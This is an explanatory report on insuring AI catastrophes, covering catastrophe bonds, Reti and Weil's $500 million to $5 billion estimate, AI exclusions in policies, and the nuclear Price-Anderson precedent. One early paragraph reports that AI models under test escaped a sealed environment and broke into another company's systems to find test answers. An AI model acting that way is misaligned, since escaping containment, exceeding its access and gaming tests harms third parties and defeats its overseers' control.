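# Mandates, disclosure rules and investor confidence as drivers of AI catastrophe insurance

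## How catastrophe risk is insured, and what AI developers can buy today

AI catastrophe insurance covers rare events in which an AI system causes or enables very large harm, such as mass casualties or at least $1 billion of damage. The most obvious buyers are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As of late 2026, the market barely exists. In January 2026 Daniel Reti proposed starting one with catastrophe bonds, which pass disaster losses to investors. Reti estimated that five developers could support up to $500 million of cover, and that legal mandates, wider participation and investor confidence could raise the figure to $3–5 billion within years.

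The insurance discussed here is mainly liability insurance. Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone else for harm. The customer pays the price of the policy, called the premium, and the insurer promises to pay damages on the customer's behalf up to a limit. Capacity is the total limit that insurers and investors are willing to supply for a risk.

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find the answers to the test, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing power, but it had no contract with OpenAI and so had little explicit leverage. By September, OpenAI had not agreed. The break-in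 did no substantial harm, but a worse one could have exposed OpenAI to liability claims from a great many third parties at once.

### Why one large loss is harder to insure than many small ones

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million, and the losses are independent. The insurer should expect ten losses a year, or $10 million, and more than twenty will occur in fewer than one year in 600. So an insurer with $20 million in premiums and reserves can promise $1 billion of coverage and almost never fail to pay.

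Now suppose all 1,000 companies run the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a single defect costs every one of them $1 million. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The $20 million it held in the independent case would cover only 2% of those claims, so it needs the full $1 billion available. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $80 million a year, eight times the average loss, compared with $1.6 million in the independent case. Signing up more customers who use the same model does not help, because each one adds to the same loss.

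The usual remedy is reinsurance, which is insurance bought by insurers. A reinsurer covers Florida hurricanes alongside Japanese earthquakes and European floods, so a loss that would bankrupt one insurer is one of many unrelated losses for the reinsurer. This works as long as the loss is small relative to the reinsurer's capital and unconnected to its other business. Allen doubts that AI losses would be unconnected, because companies in hiring, lending, health care and legal research all build on the same few models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Catastrophe cover for the developers themselves has hardly any pool to spread losses across, because there are perhaps five customers and a single claim could run to billions.

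Companies that can't find enough cover sometimes set up their own insurers. These can be mutuals, which belong to their policyholders and spread losses among them, or captives, which belong to the company they insure. A captive keeps the risk within the corporate group unless it buys reinsurance. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives. Allen calls a captive "a balance sheet partition", which seems right because it may save tax and impose some discipline but adds no outside money to pay victims.

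Insurance can also make people less careful, a problem called moral hazard. Insurers counter it by inspecting their customers, charging careless ones more and making customers bear part of each loss. They can do little of this for AI yet, because they cannot verify how a customer uses the technology. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that insurance can make companies more careful if they had too little reason to take care in the first place. An insurer that covers a whole street, for example, has more reason to pay for fireproofing a house than the homeowner does, because the insurer also benefits when the neighbours' houses are safer. Whether that holds for frontier AI depends on whether insurers can tell a safe developer from an unsafe one. The record in cyber insurance is discouraging, since Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study, which Allen discusses, that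 cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on their customers' security.

### How a catastrophe bond works

A catastrophe bond lets an insurer get coverage directly from investors rather than from reinsurers. *What is a catastrophe bond?*, by the trade news service Artemis, dates the market to the mid-1990s. The bonds have traditionally covered hurricanes and earthquakes.

For example, an insurer might want $100 million of protection against hurricanes for three years. The insurer, called the sponsor, arranges for a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal, to reinsure it and to sell $100 million of bonds to investors such as pension funds and specialist funds. The money from the bonds goes into a trust account as collateral rather than to the sponsor, and the trustee keeps it in very safe assets such as US Treasury bills. Each year the sponsor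 pays the vehicle a premium, say 6% of the $100 million limit. The vehicle adds the interest on the collateral, say 4%, and pays investors a coupon of 10%.

If a hurricane meets the bond's trigger, the condition that makes it pay, the trustee releases collateral to the sponsor and the investors lose some or all of their principal. If three years pass without such a storm, the investors get their $100 million back. Suppose the chance of a total loss is 2% a year and partial losses cannot happen. The expected loss, meaning the average annual loss as a percentage of the limit, is then 2%, and the investors collect 6% for bearing it. The extra 4 percentage points compensate them for the risk of losing everything at once and the risk that the 2% estimate is wrong.

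The sponsor need not worry whether anyone can pay after the disaster, because the money is already set aside. But this is expensive. The insurer with 1,000 independent customers backed $1 billion of limits with $20 million, whereas a fully collateralised bond needs a dollar of cash for every dollar of limit. Investors accept tying up that much cash for hurricanes partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI catastrophe might well reduce the value of technology shares and the bonds at the same time.

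Much also depends on the choice of trigger. Say a storm costs the sponsor $80 million.

- An indemnity trigger follows the sponsor's actual losses, so the bond pays $80 million. The fit is exact, but payment waits until the sponsor has settled its claims, and investors have to trust the sponsor to choose its customers and handle their claims with care. Moral hazard comes back in.
- A parametric trigger follows a measured event, for instance a wind speed of 130 miles per hour at a named weather station. Payment can be quick, and no sponsor can influence the wind. But if the station records 125, the bond pays nothing and the sponsor bears the whole $80 million. The name for such a mismatch between loss and payout is basis risk.
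- An industry-loss trigger follows the total insured losses of all insurers, as an independent firm estimates them. Investors need not study the sponsor's books. The sponsor again carries basis risk, because a storm could hit its own customers hard and leave the industry total below the threshold.

None of these suits AI very well. Liability claims take years to settle, and disputes over what a contract covers can too. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over roughly $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack and, as Allen notes, settled only in January 2024. An indemnity bond could lock up investors' collateral for that long. A parametric bond needs a measurable trigger, and no instrument measures AI harm the way a seismograph measures earthquakes. Someone would have to count deaths or dollars and also find that an AI system caused them, and lawyers would contest causation.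 An industry-loss bond needs a tally of insured AI losses, which could stay low even in a disaster if insurers exclude such losses from their policies.

AI catastrophe bonds appear to exist only as proposals so far. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* discusses them as a possible backstop for AI insurers, and Allen, whose market survey covers policies, contract amendments and captives, describes none. Some may exist unreported, because sponsors can place bonds privately. A lack of data would explain the absence. According to AI Frontiers, investors estimate risk from past damage in similar events, and such data are very hard to find for AI.

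### What Anthropic and OpenAI can buy

Anthropic filed a share prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026. In it, the company disclosed that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for liabilities from AI incidents, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). *Anthropic's risk factors include the end of humanity* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity for the harm a catastrophe could cause. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company also doubts the industry's expertise.

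Insurers face a problem of expertise as well as money. Underwriters, who decide what an insurer will cover and at what price, cannot examine some of AI developers' strongest models because the developers restrict access to them. A June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which Allen cites, concluded that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from later shareholder suits, so a prospectus's warning that something "may" happen is weak evidence, and the reported passages give no figure for Anthropic's cover. An actual loss also suggests that its cover is limited. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that its insurance did not pay the full amount. It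 is uncertain how much Anthropic paid itself. Allen writes as if the whole sum came from its balance sheet, Semafor reported in October 2025 that some of it would come from the company's own funds, and EconoFact calls the company's share unclear. The dispute was about books, so it shows a shortage of cover even for ordinary litigation.

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025, citing people familiar with the policy, that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks through Aon. Allen takes this as roughly the visible ceiling for a frontier developer, and Kalinich said at the time that the industry lacked the capacity for such companies. The figure is more than a year old and may have changed. It is less than a third of the $1 billion at which damage starts to count as catastrophic, and the policy presumably has to cover everyday lawsuits too. Reti's opening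 figure of $500 million, spread over five developers, is less than twice what OpenAI alone reportedly had in 2025, although a bond would be reserved for catastrophes.

A developer has a weak motive to buy more insurance if it is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages a court could award, because victims rather than shareholders bear any loss beyond the value of its assets. Anthropic is not judgment-proof for damages of $1 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has $131 billion on hand, according to the filing. At $10 million a death, roughly the figure US agencies use when they weigh safety rules, that would compensate for about 13,000 deaths. A severe pandemic would exhaust it many times over. Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's account, so the money is not a reserve for victims.

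A developer this rich could absorb a $500 million loss without insurance, and no policy now on sale would save it in the worst cases. Financial need is therefore a poor explanation for why it would buy catastrophe cover. If demand grows, it will probably be for another reason, such as a legal duty to insure, or customers and shareholders who insist on it.

### Exclusions and specialist policies

For the many companies that only use AI, existing cover is shrinking. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they might pay for harm it caused. Insurers call this silent cover. According to a July 2026 industry report that Allen cites, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced.

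Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, issued templates that exclude generative AI, and its exclusion for general liability policies took effect on January 1, 2026. By Allen's count, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year, and state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of such requests. The wording can be very broad. W.R. Berkley's version excludes any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentions AI. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

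However, an insurer that files an exclusion may not use it. AIG obtained permission but says it has no current plans to do so. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect worries about the insurability of AI to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should grow as it did for cyber risk. Allen replies that the cyber market took about twenty years to develop.

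Insurers also have reasons for caution other than correlated losses. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability. According to Allen's main account, AI failed three outright: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry (the customer knows far more about the risk than the insurer can). His summary lists loss frequency instead of average loss. Average loss is a problem because known losses from AI errors and misuse range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Still, more than 90% of the 600 corporate insurance decision-makers the association surveyed wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it.

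Specialist insurers fill part of the gap:

| Provider | What it covers | Reported limit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system that performs below an agreed accuracy or error rate | Not stated |
| Armilla AI | Underperformance, invented or inaccurate output, regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI agents that meet its own safety standard, with quarterly outside tests | Up to $50 million |
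| Testudo | Lawsuits against companies that use generative AI | Not stated |

Allen describes these products as the early specialist market and says it tops out at $25–50 million per customer. The insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026. AXA XL's extension to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that rely on a third party's service such as ChatGPT, although those companies probably need it more.

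A limit of $50 million is 5% of the smallest sum that counts as an AI catastrophe, and the policies cover wrong answers, failed performance and lawsuits over them. The specialist market is therefore only indirect evidence about catastrophe cover. Its insurers will cover AI risk when they can inspect the system and keep the limit small, and a catastrophe policy for a frontier developer meets neither condition.

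Developers protect themselves by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. These caps shift losses to the companies that use the models. They would protect developers much less in a catastrophe, because most of the victims would have no contract with the developer.

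### Data centres are a different risk

Some of the largest sums in news about AI and insurance are for property cover on data centres, which pays owners for damage to their buildings and equipment from events such as fires and floods. S&P Global puts the insurable value of the biggest data centre projects at $20–30 billion per location. It expects capacity shortages to keep the industry from insuring them fully, though it also sees a huge opportunity for growth. Insurers have long experience with fires and storms, and a fire at one data centre does not cause fires at distant ones. Property cover also does not pay people harmed by an AI model. Billions in new insurance capacity for data centres would therefore not show that insurers had become more willing to cover AI catastrophes.

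### The remedies CSIS proposed

Allen recommends four measures meant to make insurers more willing to sell. Fathom, a nonprofit, paid for the research, and one of the four is Fathom's own idea.

He would start with a shared database of AI incidents. Companies would report to it voluntarily and anonymously in return for some protection from penalties, as US pilots do with near misses. A statute would require them to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. The database should help insurers price common failures. It would help less with catastrophes, because ideally it would contain only near misses of that kind.

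He also wants federal and state officials to meet before the exclusion templates become standard. They would recommend how broad exclusions should be, identify what American businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each line of business covers AI. Lloyd's of London imposed a similar rule for cyber risk from 2019. A declaration rule would produce some new exclusions, but buyers would find out whether they were covered before they had a claim.

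Fathom proposes independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems against measurable standards. Insurers could rely on their findings when they cannot inspect the systems themselves. Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own examiners, as banks chose and paid the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen answers that verifiers would need a public licence, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. The share ban addresses conflicts of interest from shareholding, but it does not obviously stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed verifier.

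A federal backstop, a government promise to pay losses above a set level, is the measure that bears most directly on catastrophe. Allen would model it on the US scheme for nuclear plants. Private insurance would pay first, then a pool funded by the whole industry, then the government. The July industry report suggested about $500 million for the private layer and a pool in the low tens of billions. Allen would wait to introduce the backstop until loss data exist, and would have Congress define in advance which AI failures qualify. He thinks the nuclear comparison is limited because a reactor accident happens in one place, while a faulty model can cause losses at thousands of companies with no common regulator.

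GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more optimistic about private capacity. It argues that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on an eight-part programme that includes incident data, catastrophe models, standards and pricing. Those limits are of the same order of magnitude as Reti's $3–5 billion, but they are for insurance on AI agents, which would mostly pay for failures short of catastrophe. Both this paper and the CSIS paper are mainly about how to get insurers to sell cover. Allen's database and backstop would not require a developer with $131 billion in hand to buy it.

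## The estimate that AI catastrophe cover could grow from $500 million to $5 billion

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), an opinion article, gives the $3–5 billion forecast in half a sentence. Reti and Weil calculate the initial figure of up to $500 million, but not how much mandates, wider participation and investor confidence would each add to it. Their figures can be used to estimate each contribution, and on those figures investor confidence matters less than how much developers are willing or required to spend.

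### A bond priced on a safety score

Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk, and his co-author Gabriel Weil is a law professor. They want frontier developers to sponsor bonds without an insurer in between. A developer would pay investors a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on its score on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. An industry consortium or a standards authority would compile the index from the work of groups that already test models for dangerous abilities, such as METR and Apollo Research. Developers would also have to publish technical risk figures and let in outside auditors.

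Reti and Weil compare the index to a credit rating. Rating agencies can check their grades against decades of defaults, but an AI index has no catastrophes to check against. The testing groups measure, for example, whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and someone would have to turn their results into an annual chance of loss. Even if the index got that chance wrong, it might still rank developers correctly, which would be enough to charge careless developers more than careful ones.

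The saving would be small at first. On $100 million of cover, a surcharge that varied by 4 percentage points would save the safest developer $4 million a year compared with the riskiest. Reti and Weil estimate that developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, so $4 million would hardly change their plans. On $1 billion of cover, the saving would be $40 million, which is large enough for a finance department to take into account.

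Reti and Weil's article leaves open what would trigger a payout. One option is a hybrid, in which a measured technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it. That would secure the money early, but victims would still have to wait for the court. One reader asked in the comments what it would mean for an AI to control resources held in a person's name, and what should happen if an AI helped someone obtain a biological weapon. Investors would want the answers to such questions written into the contract before they bought.

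### How five developers get to $500 million

Reti and Weil suppose that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each pay $10 million a year for cover, or $50 million in all. They put the expected annual loss at 2% of the limit. For the risk multiple, which is the ratio of the price of cover to its expected loss, they choose 4–6. This is somewhat above the 2–5 they find for past catastrophe bonds, because investors charge more for novel risks.

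Annual cost = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the limit

Dividing $50 million by 14% gives $357 million of collateral, and dividing it by 10% gives $500 million.

The formula is unusual. The industry normally calculates the multiple by dividing the spread, which is what investors earn on top of the interest on the collateral, by the expected loss, as in Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and ILS average multiple by year*. On that definition, a multiple of 4–6 means a cost of 8–12%, and $50 million buys about $420–625 million of cover. Reti and Weil add the expected loss once more, so their 4–6 equals 5–7 on the usual scale. They cite Artemis for the historical range, so they may have mixed up the two definitions. If so, their estimate is slightly too low.

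The guess that each developer would spend $10 million matters far more. Reti and Weil's only argument for it is that companies with such large safety budgets could plausibly afford it. Each developer would get $71–100 million of cover for that money, at most a third of what OpenAI reportedly had in 2025. The market could still be smaller than they calculate, or zero, although they call their result a floor.

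Investors have the money for a market of this size. The catastrophe bond market was $67.6 billion in late November 2026, according to Artemis, so $5 billion would be about 7% of it. In December 2025 the California FAIR Plan, the state's insurer of last resort, sponsored a single wildfire bond of $750 million (Artemis, *Catastrophe bond ILS market report Q4 2025*, 2026), which is more than the $500 million estimated for the entire AI market at the start.

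### What it would take to reach $3 billion

The amount of cover developers can buy equals their total premium divided by the price per dollar of cover, so a tenfold increase in cover requires more premium, a lower price or both. At Reti and Weil's price of 10–14%, $3 billion of cover would cost at least $300 million a year and $5 billion would cost up to $700 million, which is 6 to 14 times their starting figure of $50 million.

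If developers instead never pay more than $50 million in total, greater investor confidence cannot raise cover to $5 billion unless investors come to believe that a payout is much less likely than 2% a year. If the multiple in Reti and Weil's formula falls to 2, the bottom of their historical range, the cost of cover falls to 6% of the limit, and $50 million buys about $830 million. Even if investors charged only the expected loss, and so earned nothing for taking the risk, the limit would be $2.5 billion.

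$50 million a year would buy the limits below. The multiple has its usual definition, spread divided by expected loss.

| Expected loss per year | Multiple of 2 | Multiple of 4 | Multiple of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5.0 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 1% | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion | $830 million |
| 2% | $1.25 billion | $625 million | $420 million |
| 5% | $500 million | $250 million | $170 million |

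Only one of the twelve cases reaches $3 billion, and it assumes that investors would accept a total of 1% a year for bearing an AI risk, which seems very optimistic. Across the catastrophe bond market, investors were earning 2.84 percentage points above expected loss in late December 2025, according to Artemis, mostly for natural disasters they had known for decades. An AI bond with a 2% expected loss and that average margin would cost 4.84% a year, so $50 million would buy just over $1 billion of cover.

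Cover could reach $5 billion much more easily if developers paid more in premiums. A law requiring five developers to hold $600 million to $1 billion of cover each would produce a total of $3–5 billion, provided that someone supplied it. At an annual price of 10–14% of the cover, each developer would pay $60–140 million a year. Anthropic alone has more than 900 times $140 million on hand.

Ten developers could also buy $3.3 billion of cover without any law requiring it, if each paid $20 million and premiums were 6% of the cover. But that would require twice as many buyers, twice the budget per buyer and roughly half the price, and the additional buyers would be smaller companies. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had annualised revenue of about $100 million in mid-2025, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), so a $20 million premium would have been a fifth of its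 revenue.

Mandates therefore mainly affect demand, while disclosure and familiarity mainly affect price. Wider participation adds premium and can also lower the price if the newcomers' failures are largely unrelated to those of existing developers. Cyber catastrophe bonds suggest that a lower price alone does not increase sales much. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports that the extra return investors demand for novelty has shrunk, but that the rating agency AM Best expects bond sales to stay modest until the underlying cyber insurance market grows.

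### The 2% guess and the shared limit

An expected loss of 2% corresponds to a total loss about once in 50 years. Reti and Weil do not derive the 2% figure, and they acknowledge that the true probability is highly uncertain. Any error in it would directly affect the estimate, because doubling the expected loss at a given multiple halves the cover that $50 million can buy.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the US government to write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and have insurers estimate the losses, as the Treasury already does every year for terrorism. That may make better estimates possible, because it would help investors judge how much damage a given event would do. But they would still need to estimate the event's probability, which mostly determines the expected loss on a bond with a fixed limit.

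Reti and Weil argue that even a failed sale would be informative, because it would signal that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. That is possible, but investors could also stay away because they distrusted the trigger or thought the developer was hiding something, and an outsider could not easily tell which reason applied. Trout and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, doubt that bond prices can reveal much about AI risk, since the products are complex and developers know far more than investors. Someone would still have to do the expensive work of assessing the risk before the bond was issued.

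It is also unclear whether each developer would have its own bond. Reti and Weil describe collateral "available to draw from in the event of a covered catastrophe", which sounds like one pool for all five. If each developer independently has a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe that empties the pool, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. At four times the expected loss, the pool would cost 38% of its value a year, and $50 million would buy only $130 million of cover. The pool would have a 2% expected loss only if each developer's chance were about 0.4%.

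If each developer had a separate bond, the 2% could apply to each one, but each would have only its own $71–100 million to draw on. In a shared pool, every developer could draw on the full amount until one of them used it up, which would leave the others without the cover they had paid for. Careful developers would also subsidise careless ones, except to the extent that the index surcharge corrected for this.

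### The link to AI shares

Reti and Weil concede that, unlike a hurricane, an event bad enough to trigger an AI bond would probably also lower AI share prices. Investors are already heavily exposed to those shares. The top AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT, according to Trout and colleagues.

Investors value an extra dollar more when they are poorer. If an AI catastrophe reduced an investor's total wealth by 20%, a dollar would then be worth (1/0.8)³, or about 1.95, times as much to them as in normal times, using a standard measure of risk aversion with a coefficient of 3. By this rough calculation, the investor needs almost 4% a year to break even on a 2% chance of loss. At that price, $50 million buys about $1.3 billion of cover. The extra return compensates investors for losing money when they are already poorer,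 so they would still require it even if they were familiar with the risk and confident in the estimate.

Reti and Weil suggest that investors could hedge by betting against technology stocks. A full hedge looks expensive. If a catastrophe would wipe out a $100 million bond and reduce AI share prices by 30%, the investor would have to bet against $333 million of shares to recover the $100 million. If those shares rise by 10% in an ordinary year, the bet loses $33 million, while the bond pays a coupon of $10–14 million plus interest. A pension fund that already owns AI shares could sell some of them instead, but it would give up the returns on the shares it sold.

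The link could be weaker for the smallest catastrophes. A $1 billion loss is small compared with the trillions of dollars investors have put into AI companies, and share prices might recover quickly unless governments responded with strict new rules. A bond that covered only much larger disasters would be less likely to pay out, but its losses would be more likely to coincide with a crash.

### How disclosure could lower the price

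A related design, the AI risk bond, includes an explicit model of how investors would price it. It deals with misbehaviour by today's systems, such as confident errors where accuracy matters, rather than with catastrophes. Each developer writes its own trigger, and accredited auditors rate the result. Investors who find a trigger too loose or vague demand a higher return or refuse to buy.

In the model, an investor has one unit of money and two choices. A safe asset returns *r*. The bond returns *R*, or nothing if the AI system does enough harm to meet the trigger, which happens with probability *p*. The investor's dislike of risk is *a*. In a competitive market *R* settles at the level where the investor is indifferent between the two, and solving for it gives:

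R = r + (1/a) × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p·e^(ar))]

With a safe return of 4% (*r* = 1.04) and a 2% chance of loss, a risk-neutral investor wants 2.1 percentage points more than the safe asset pays. This premium rises to 7.7 points when *a* is 2 and 19.4 points when *a* is 3. When *a* is 4 there is no solution, so the investor will not buy the bond at any price. The model exaggerates this sensitivity because it assumes the investor puts everything into one bond, whereas a real fund would put in 1% or 2% of its money. Still, two investors who agree about the probability may disagree widely about the price, and Reti and Weil's multiple of 4–6 does not reflect that disagreement.

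Disclosure affects *p*, the chance of a payout. Investors estimate the AI system's average effect with some uncertainty, and the trigger is set far out on the harmful side. If the average effect is 0, the trigger is −4 and the uncertainty is 1 in the model's units, *p* is 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%. If disclosure reduces the uncertainty to 0.8, *p* falls to 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.7%. More disclosure could therefore lower the expected loss as well as the multiple, but the table above shows that both would have to fall a lot for $50 million to buy $3 billion of cover.

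Disclosure lowers the price only if investors find the information reassuring. An audit that found weak security would reduce their uncertainty but still push the price up, because a payout would seem more likely. The model supports the idea that disclosure can make cover cheaper, but it omits the number of bonds that developers want to sell, so it cannot support a forecast of the market's size.

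### Why a rich developer would buy

Reti and Weil expect some developers to want protection because lawsuits have begun. In November 2025, seven families sued, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. A catastrophe bond would not pay for those suits, so they are a weak reason to buy one.

A better reason is that the cash from a bond would already be in the trust account when claims arrived. After a catastrophe, a developer's shares would fall and its lenders would be wary, so it might struggle to raise money. The cash would be worth more to a loss-making start-up than to Google, although $71–100 million would not rescue either from a multibillion-dollar claim.

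Flo and Rudolf, two founders who spent a month planning an AI insurance company before dropping the idea, concluded that frontier labs are poor customers because most are large enough to do without outside insurance and they understand the risk much better than an insurer can. The pair spoke to 15 people in the insurance industry and interviewed 20 potential customers. They concentrated on start-ups that build products on other companies' models, so their view of the labs rests more on judgement than on the interviews. Many interviewees said that money would not make up for a public failure, because the real damage would be to the company's reputation. That probably applies to frontier developers as well.

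Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each very likely pay even a $20 billion liability. Large, diversified companies still buy insurance, partly because insurers also handle claims and help prevent losses, often better than the customer could. A catastrophe bond provides few such services beyond the money itself.

In 2020 Alphabet turned to catastrophe bonds for earthquake insurance, according to a news report that Trout cites. This is some evidence against the sceptics, since it suggests that a very rich technology company will sometimes arrange such cover even though it could afford the loss. But investors can study California's faults about as well as Alphabet can, and nothing Alphabet does makes an earthquake more likely. They can't study the risk of an AI catastrophe as well as the company developing the AI can, and that company's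 actions can make a catastrophe more likely.

The proposed bonds would also be expensive. Liability cover for technology companies' errors typically costs 0.3–3% of the limit a year, by Trout's figures. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that, under a mandate, a few of them might offer catastrophe cover of a few hundred million dollars at 6–10%, which is still less than Reti and Weil's 10–14% for the bonds. Trout doesn't expect insurers to supply much more than $500 million. If that is right, ordinary insurers could undercut the bonds at the initial $500 million, and the bonds would be most useful for larger sums, which developers have shown little sign of wanting to insure. Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds, which require costly full collateral, supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

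Developers know more about their own risks than investors do, which also creates a problem of adverse selection. At a price of 12% a year, a developer that cares only about average costs gains from a bond only if it thinks the chance of a payout is above 12%. A developer that puts the chance at 1% would pay twelve times its expected claims. The keenest buyers would therefore be companies with private reasons to worry. Investors who realised this would raise the price, and more of the safer developers would drop out. Good audits would reduce the problem, but only to the extent that auditors had access to the same information as the developer.

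A mandate would make careful developers buy cover as well as careless ones, so buying it would no longer be a sign that a developer is risky. The mandate could therefore lower the price of cover while raising demand. Both effects depend on developers buying from outside insurers, and Trout expects the largest developers to use their own captive insurers if the law allows it.

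## Compulsory liability insurance for US nuclear plants

Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has required US nuclear plants to carry liability insurance, which gives nearly seventy years of evidence on whether a mandate makes catastrophe cover grow. The money available to victims of one accident has risen from $560 million to about $16.3 billion. Almost all of the growth came from plant operators, whom Congress made liable for one another's accidents. After inflation, private insurers provide less cover per accident than they did in 1957.

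### Why insurers formed a pool

Until 1954, federal law largely kept nuclear fuel out of private hands. When Congress lifted the restrictions, the lack of insurance became a serious obstacle to private nuclear power. Insurers had no loss history to estimate the risk from, few reactors to spread it across, and little premium income to cover a disaster. They had never offered another American industry more than $15 million of cover, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a study by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

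In 1956 a group of insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, and offered $60 million of coverage per reactor. Each member takes a fixed share of the premiums and losses on every policy, and none has to pay another member's share. A company with 2% of the pool would have risked $1.2 million on a reactor, an amount it could easily afford to lose.

The pool is older than the Act, so the mandate did not create the first $60 million by itself. But $60 million was not enough to reassure the electricity companies and equipment suppliers that would build and run the plants. They told Congress that without a limit on their liability, they would probably stay out of the industry.

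The 1957 Act capped liability at $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 dollars. Operators had to buy as much private insurance as the market would sell on reasonable terms, which was $60 million, and the federal government promised to pay the next $500 million of damages. Because operators had to buy only what was available, no plant could be closed for lacking insurance that nobody sold. The rule also let insurers decide how much private cover was compulsory.

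The operator's policy also protects anyone else who is legally liable for the accident, such as the reactor's designer or a maintenance contractor. Without this rule, each supplier would want its own policy. Insurers could then face claims under many policies for the same accident, and would offer less coverage on each. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, which keeps the risk in one place. AI exclusions now similarly remove risk from ordinary policies, but insurers have not built a pool to cover it.

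In 1966 Congress made claims easier to win. After a severe release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defences, and victims need to prove only their injury or damage, its cost, and that the radiation caused it. They do not have to show that anyone was careless. Causation can still be hard to prove, because a cancer may appear decades after exposure.

### How the two layers pay for an accident

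The first layer is now $500 million of insurance from the pool for each site. That amount must cover all claims over the life of the policy, though the pool has generally agreed to restore it after paying claims.

The second layer consists of retrospective premiums, which operators pay only after an accident. If damages exceed $500 million, operators split the excess equally across all 95 participating reactors, up to $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise this limit to $165.9 million. Together the layers provide about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

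If an accident causes $4.5 billion of damage to the public, the pool pays the first $500 million. Reactor operators pay the remaining $4 billion, which comes to $42.1 million per reactor. The law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the operators pay that amount in the first year and the other $17.4 million in the second. The operator that had the accident pays no more per reactor than the others.

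An accident that caused $20 billion of damage would exhaust both layers and leave $3.7 billion uncovered. The operators would need about seven years to pay their share at the annual maximum. Congress has promised to consider further compensation in such a case, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

The second nuclear layer costs operators very little in advance, unlike a catastrophe bond, but victims depend on the operators' ability to pay after an accident. If some operators default, the pool will advance up to $30 million for one accident, less than a fifth of what a single reactor can owe.

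Congress created the second layer in 1975, at $5 million per reactor. The layer reached $400 million in November 1982, when the regulator licensed the 80th large reactor. Together with the pool's $160 million, that equalled the original $560 million limit, which effectively ended the government's promise to pay for large operating reactors. In 1988 Congress raised the maximum to $63 million per reactor, which took the total from under $1 billion to $7.3 billion. Insurers contributed only $40 million of that increase.

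### Private cover has shrunk after inflation

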